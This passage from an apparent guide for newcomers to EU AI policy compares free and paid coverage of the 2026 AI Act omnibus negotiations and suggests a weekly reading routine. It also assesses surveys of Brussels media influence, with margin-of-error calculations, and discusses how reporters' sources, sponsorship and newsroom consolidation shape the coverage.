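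The Council's note was far more detailed than any of the free reports. It described a six-part offer to Parliament, including guidelines to prevent duplicate procedures and a narrower definition of "safety component" that would leave fewer products in the high-risk category. Parliament had briefly seemed ready to accept the offer during the trilogue. The secretariat then asked governments how much further they would go. They could stand by the offer, add a deadline of August 2027 for the Commission to deal with overlapping rules, extend those measures to more of the Act's obligations, or move the machinery law to Section B.

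The opening lines of the MLex article gave free readers the essentials within hours of the breakdown, though their estimate of two weeks turned out to be too long. Only subscribers could read the rest, which may have included the positions of individual governments or an account of the final hours. Either would have been valuable to a lobbyist.

Negotiators reached a deal at the next trilogue, which began on 6 May. All three institutions announced it the following morning, as Bristows' *AI Act Omnibus* noted, so anyone could read the outcome on an official website that day. COREPER confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The free sources were enough for a newcomer who wanted to understand the new rules, but a campaigner who wanted to influence the machinery compromise needed the four options before 6 May, and the free reports didn't provide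 them.

### Where free sources fall short

The EU AI Act Newsletter appears every two weeks, which is too slow to keep up with a negotiation that moves in days. Its 4 May issue reported that there was no date for new talks, although the ambassadors' note had given one four days earlier. The next issue, on 20 May, covered the deal 13 days after the institutions had announced it. Law firms and the IAPP filled much of that gap, but readers had to look for their coverage.

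Free digests also depend on the reporting they help people avoid paying for. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* includes short extracts from the 15 issues published between mid-May and early December 2024. Seven of those extracts cite Euractiv, Politico or MLex, and the full issues may well cite them more often. In July 2024 the newsletter summarised a letter from seven members of Parliament but warned readers that the letter itself was behind Politico's paywall. A summary can pass on a reporter's main finding, but readers can't check the document's wording or see what the summary left out.

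This matters most for political information that never appears in official papers. The issue of 4 May relayed Henning's report that Germany's Social Democrats had urged their European lawmakers not to weaken the Act, against the wishes of their coalition partner, Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Anyone who learned of that split from the newsletter had two days before the trilogue to use it to influence the German position.

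Publishers also choose stories that reflect their interests, which for the Future of Life Institute means AI risk. Two of the four items in the legislative section on 4 May were about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both came from Politico and were real news, and the summary of the trilogue was even-handed. But a reader interested in AI at work or in policing might need a different digest. Law firms have a reason to emphasise deadlines and legal uncertainty, since they sell advice on both. Reading two digests from publishers with different aims is an easy way to notice what one of them leaves out.

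Official documents are not neutral either. In its note to the ambassadors, the Council's secretariat called its own side's offer "very generous", which Parliament's negotiators evidently disputed. Formal requests for unpublished papers are also slow. The person who asked for the Council's Politico invoices waited from 27 June to 11 August 2025 for a partial answer. By comparison, the restricted note came only six days before the trilogue it was meant to prepare.

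### A weekly routine with no budget

The routine below takes four hours a week, though that figure is illustrative. Someone with less time should cut the news before cutting time spent reading the law.

| Day | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Read the latest *EU AI Act Newsletter*, or another free digest in the weeks between issues. Pick one story to follow up. | 45 minutes |
| Tuesday | Read one article of the AI Act with the recitals that explain it and any annex it refers to. The Future of Life Institute's free AI Act Explorer makes this easier. | 90 minutes |
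| Wednesday | Check the Commission's AI pages, the agendas of the Parliament committees in charge and, when a bill is under negotiation, Zenner's archive. | 30 minutes |
| Thursday | Trace Monday's story back to its sources: the open lines of the original report, then the official document if there is one. | 45 minutes |
| Friday | Skim the free headlines from Rapporteur, Politico, MLex and Euronews. Write a few sentences on what changed and when the next decision is due. | 30 minutes |

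People are most likely to skip Thursday's task, but it teaches the difference between a proposal, a negotiating position and a final text, which headlines often fail to distinguish. The Friday notes become a record of which outlets reported early and which were accurate. After a few months, a reader will have some evidence for deciding whether a paid service would help, and can ask a new employer for the one that covers their work.

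The schedule should change when a law is close to agreement. In the week of a trilogue, reading the free headlines for ten minutes each morning will be more useful than a long session on Friday. Time spent reading the law itself should shift to the clauses in dispute, which in late April 2026 would have been Article 6 and Annex I.

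## Whether EU policy people share these outlets, and how far to rely on them

A newcomer who follows a free routine like this one may still worry about missing what everyone else in Brussels has read. If policy staff start the day with the same few stories, someone who hasn't read them will find meetings harder to follow. This is a good reason to read the trade press only if people in the field share these outlets and the reporting is reliable. Two surveys offer evidence on shared reading. To judge the reporting, a newcomer has to look at how journalists get their stories and who pays for their work.

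### Which outlets Brussels journalists name

In February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the European Union invited 917 accredited journalists to fill in a questionnaire, and 143 did. In the results, published in the Council's *Live from Brussels II*, 88% named Politico among the three news organisations with the most influence over the agenda in Brussels, and 74% named the Financial Times. Euractiv and Reuters each got 26%, and Bloomberg got 19%. Respondents also turned to these outlets most often when researching their own stories.

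Online-only journalists were overrepresented in the survey. They made up more than a third of respondents, compared with 17% of accredited journalists, and some respondents may have named their own employer. If 35% of respondents worked online-only and every mention of Euractiv came from them, reducing that group's weight to 17% would cut Euractiv's figure from 26% to about 13%. Politico's figure is much safer, because it would still be about 85% after the same adjustment even if every online-only journalist had named it.

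Journalists are also not the people a newcomer to AI policy most needs to keep up with. A story can shape what correspondents cover without reaching the official who drafts guidance on high-risk systems. When the secretariat asked journalists which topics they cover, none of the 19 options was technology or digital policy. More than two-thirds of accredited journalists describe themselves as generalists, so their favourite outlets may not be the best ones on AI.

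### The EU Media Poll

The EU Media Poll asks members of the European Parliament, staff of the EU institutions and Brussels "opinion formers" which media influence their decisions. The pollster Savanta has run it since 2016 with the public relations firm Burson, formerly BCW. BCW had a commercial interest in the subject. In BCW's *EU Media Poll 2022* (2022), the head of its Brussels office recommended the poll to communications professionals who want to influence EU decision-makers.

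In a 2022 survey of 213 people, 80% rated Politico "very" or "fairly" influential, compared with 53% for Euractiv and 11% for MLex, according to MediaPost's *Politico Seen As Top New Source By EU Decision-Makers*. Savanta interviewed 170 people the following year, and on the same measure Politico and The Economist each scored 74% and MLex 15%, according to Burson's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023). Only 36% called Politico "very" influential in 2023.

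Burson's *EU Media Poll 2025 Launch* (2025) advertised the poll in advance as "the definitive survey of media consumption among EU decision-makers". Burson presented the results on 28 May, with Euractiv again fifth. Three days later, Euractiv questioned the small sample and reported that the researcher behind the poll had admitted serious flaws. Euractiv had a commercial reason to criticise a poll that its main rival often wins, but its objection to the sample size also applies to the earlier editions.

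If a pollster picks people at random, the margin of error (how far chance could move the result) is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) at the usual 95% confidence level, where n is the number of people interviewed. That is about 7.5 percentage points either way for the 170 respondents of 2023, and about 22 points for the 20 members of Parliament among them. If half of those 20 had called an outlet influential, the true share among all members could have been anywhere from 28% to 72%.

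Comparing two years adds the uncertainty of both samples. The last column of this table shows how large a change must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2023 figures for Euractiv and EUobserver are the 2022 results plus the rises Burson reported.

| Outlet | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points | Change needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 80% | 74% | −6 | About 9 |
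| Reuters | 77% | 68% | −9 | About 9 |
| Financial Times | 73% | 73% | 0 | About 9 |
| The Economist | 69% | 74% | +5 | About 9 |
| Euractiv | 53% | 59% | +6 | About 10 |
| EUobserver | 48% | 55% | +7 | About 10 |
| MLex | 11% | 15% | +4 | About 7 |

MLex's apparent rise, from about 23 people in the first year to 25 or 26 in the second, is too small to show whether MLex became more influential. Politico's fall and Euractiv's rise could also be chance. The change for Reuters is borderline, but one borderline result is not surprising in a comparison of this many outlets.

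Even these margins are optimistic, because they assume a random sample. Burson's method note gives the dates and the number of people in each group, but not how Savanta found them or how many refused. If people who follow the media closely were more willing to take part, a larger sample would not correct the bias. The mix of respondents has also changed. Press Gazette reported that 76 members of Parliament took part in 2018, almost four times as many as in 2023. The opinion formers that year included journalists, so the poll partly measured journalists' views of the media.

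Opinion formers made up just over half of the 2023 sample, and 80% of them considered Politico influential. Subtracting them from the total leaves a figure of about 67% for members of Parliament and institution staff together. Staff rated The Economist highest, at 72%. A newcomer who joins the Commission may therefore find that colleagues rely somewhat less on Politico than the full sample does, but the sample included only 60 staff, so the difference could be due to chance.

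Some outlets have read far too much into small gaps in poll results. EU Reporter's *#EuMediaPoll* announced that the site was more influential than the Guardian Online based on 8% against 6% in the 2016 poll, a difference of about four people in a sample of about 200.

The large gaps are harder to dismiss. Politico was far ahead of MLex in both years, and separate surveys of journalists and decision-makers put it at or near the top. Euractiv's 26% among journalists is compatible with its 53% among decision-makers, because the journalists could name only three outlets and the decision-makers could rate as many as they liked. Someone who wants to read what people across EU policy read would do better to start with Politico and the Financial Times than with Euractiv or MLex.

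The results are much less informative about AI policy. The published rankings have no separate figures for people who work on AI, and influence is not the same as readership. An official may read Politico every morning but deny that it affects any decision, or may rarely read The Economist but like to be thought of as a reader. MLex could score low among all EU decision-makers, many of whom work on farming or transport, and still be read by everyone in a law firm's AI team. The published figures also do not separate Politico's free site from Politico Pro, so Politico's high score is a weak reason to pay for the professional service. All the figures for Euractiv predate its change of name.

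### The view that contacts matter more

Decision-makers in the same poll said people influenced them more than the media did. In 2022, 94% said professional colleagues influenced their decisions, 14 points more than said the same of Politico. The figure for colleagues fell by eight points in 2023, but colleagues and personal contacts remained the top two sources of influence. Earlier editions had similar results. In 2018 Savanta reported 93% each for colleagues and personal contacts, and 69% for Politico. In 2020 BCW reported 90% for personal and professional relationships, only slightly more than the 89% for information from EU institutions and member states.

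These figures support a third view, that meeting people matters more for newcomers than reading, whether paid or free. Much of the conversation in Brussels isn't available through any subscription. In 2023, 75% of the poll's respondents used WhatsApp at least once a week, and in 2022 three in ten used Signal that often, with especially high use among officials. A junior colleague in the right group chat may hear about a change of position before any newsletter reports it. The Talos Network's alumni group and week of meetings in Brussels reflect much the same idea.

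But the comparison is slightly unfair to the media. "Professional colleagues" covers everyone a person works with, while Politico is a single outlet. Colleagues also pass on what they have read, so a story can influence an official who never saw it. The poll cannot show how often this happens.

Newcomers also have less choice about relying on the trade press than people already in the field. They can subscribe to a newsletter today, but it may take months to find colleagues who share information with them. Reading the news can help them meet people, since a sensible question about this week's news is an easy way to start a conversation after a panel event. But they need to leave time to attend these events. Someone who spends ten hours a week on the news and has spoken to nobody who works on the AI Act should probably read less and meet more people.

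Fewer people may also read the same newsletter each morning than it seems. The share of decision-makers who usually got their information from email newsletters fell from 79% in 2022 to 56% in 2023. Sampling error alone can't explain a drop that large, but a change in the question or in the people interviewed could. The share for online news sites was 75%.

### Where reporters get their information

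Most EU news comes from people who have a reason to talk to reporters. About four in five journalists in the Council's survey rated off-the-record briefings as highly important. At these briefings, officials explain their institution's position, usually on condition that reporters do not name them. The briefings help journalists understand complicated negotiations, but they also let an institution give its version to many newsrooms at once. A reader who then sees the same "EU official" in three publications may mistake one person's briefing for independent confirmation.

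The share of journalists who rated spokespersons for the Council's rotating presidency highly as sources rose from 34% in 2021 to 67% in 2026. The country that holds the presidency leads the Council's side in trilogues for six months and usually wants to finish laws before its turn ends. Its spokesperson therefore has a reason to describe a deal as close and to blame a delay on Parliament. Parliament's staff have the opposite incentive. The Parliament official who called the three governments' 2023 paper "a declaration of war" may have been sincere, but looking immovable also helped Parliament at that point.

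Almost all journalists (97%) now use messaging apps as a source of information. The Council runs its own Signal groups for the press, and 91% of respondents regularly use what it shares there. Sources can react to a proposal by message within minutes, which makes reporting faster. They can also pick one sentence from a long document and send it without the rest.

People leak drafts for different reasons. An official who dislikes a proposal may want to alert its opponents while they can still stop it, and a supporter may want to test the reaction before committing to it. Sometimes a government leaks its own demand so that dropping it later would be embarrassing. An authentic draft can still mislead, because the leaker chose which version to release and when. The January 2024 leak was easier to judge than most because Bertuzzi published the full document, so readers could check the reporting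 against it.

Reporters know all this, and good ones call the other side, but they have less time for it now. In the 2026 survey, 86% of journalists said their time for researching stories had decreased over the previous five years, up from 66% in 2021. An experienced specialist needs less time to recognise a one-sided briefing, which gives the trade press an advantage over a general newsroom.

Readers can do some of this checking themselves by counting the sources behind a story rather than the outlets that carry it. On 29 October 2025, for example, Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews, in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, that the technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), published the same day, added that AI was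 the most lobbied topic in the first half of that year and that large technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day. The figures may well be right, but the second report doesn't independently confirm the first, because both drew on the same research by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

With that much lobbying, companies are likely to be the source of some stories about the AI Act. The Council's secretariat asked journalists how important lobbyists were as sources, but its report doesn't include the answers.

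### Sponsors and paying readers

Companies can also reach journalists through funding. AlgorithmWatch's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics* describes technology companies' funding of European media as so widespread and opaque that journalists may not know whether their own employer receives any. Google holds a yearly invitation-only conference for media professionals and helps fund others, including the journalism festival in Perugia. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, was writing about European journalism in general, and its account does not show that a sponsor has changed a story about the AI Act in Euractiv, Politico or MLex.

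Sponsorship has been part of the Brussels trade press's business. Euractiv organised more than 70 events in 2018, most of them sponsored. A company that pays for a debate on AI rules may get to suggest the theme or put one of its staff on the panel, even if it has no say over the news pages. Attendees can check who paid, which groups are missing from the panel, and what the outlet's policy is on choosing speakers. They can also check whether it clearly labels sponsored articles and newsletters.

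In EUalive's *The Brussels press corps is not shrinking in bodies*, Dafydd ab Iago, president of the International Press Association in Brussels, says that journalists go through a rigorous accreditation process meant to ensure that their income comes from professional media organisations. He contrasts them with social media influencers, who do not have to disclose who pays them. Accreditation protects readers from a reporter who is secretly on a company's payroll, but it does not tell them who sponsors the reporter's employer.

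Subscriptions make an outlet less dependent on sponsors. Rapporteur (formerly Euractiv), which has turned towards paying readers, has also dropped its editorial mission of being pro-European but critical of the EU institutions, according to EUalive. Dropping that mission removes one possible source of bias, but paying readers have interests too. Companies and law firms buy more subscriptions than small charities can, so an editor who wants to keep them has a reason to prioritise compliance deadlines over the effects of AI on people who apply for jobs or benefits. This probably leaves a gap in coverage, which is harder to notice than an error.

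### Fewer newsrooms

Brussels had 842 accredited journalists in 2025, about as many as in 2020 (811) but far fewer than at the 2013 peak of 1,330. They work for fewer organisations than in 2020. The number of Belgian-based outlets, which include some pan-European media, fell from 57 to 42, and the number of British outlets fell from 54 to 37. Freelancers went from at least a quarter of the press corps to 12% over the same period, though changes to the accreditation rules may explain some of the drop.

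At a discussion of the study in August 2026, the Council's head of media relations, Romain Sadet, acknowledged a "big concentration, consolidation, to the detriment of smaller newsrooms". Journalists there named Politico, Euractiv and Contexte among the outlets that had benefited. EUalive, which reported the discussion, is one of the smaller newsrooms and so has a stake in the subject, but the Council's figures support the general point.

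With fewer outlets to choose from, policy people are more likely to read the same ones, but mistakes are also harder to catch. Journalists use Politico and the other leading outlets for their own research, so an error or a one-sided account there can spread to papers across Europe, and fewer newsrooms are left to correct it. For example, Cyprus chaired the Council's side of the Digital Omnibus talks in spring 2026, when presidency spokespersons had become a major source. Only one Cypriot news organisation had accreditation in 2025, down from six in 2020, so few reporters in Brussels would have known the Cypriot officials well enough to tell when they were bluffing.

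Outlets also make small errors without any motive. In its report on the August discussion, EUalive wrote that 60% of journalists considered proactive correction an effective response to disinformation, but the figure in the Council's study is 50%. The mistake is harmless and takes a minute to find, because the study is free online. Readers can't check a story based on a confidential draft this way until somebody publishes the document.

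### Evidence that would settle both questions

A readership survey of people who work on AI policy would settle most of the argument about whether they read the same outlets. It should include staff at the AI Office, parliamentary assistants, national officials who handle digital files, and people who follow the AI Act for companies, law firms and campaign groups. The researchers would need to draw names at random from these groups and report how many people refused to take part. Questions about "influence" would be less useful than asking which outlets people opened in the past week, whether they used a free or paid version, and which story they last discussed with a colleague. If, for illustration, 600 people in Brussels worked mainly on AI policy, 235 replies from a random sample would give a margin of error of about five percentage points.

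Testing reliability would take more patience. Researchers could collect, say, 100 specific claims about AI law from each outlet and compare them with the documents that later became public. They would have to score separately whether a draft contained what the reporter described and whether the reporter was right about what would happen next. With 100 claims and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is small enough to identify a careless outlet but too large to rank two good ones.

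Until someone does this work, a newcomer can do a much smaller version by asking five people who have the kind of job the newcomer wants what they read that morning and who paid for it. Five people are too few to represent Brussels as a whole, but their answers may be a better guide to one office than a poll of 170 people who mostly work on something else.
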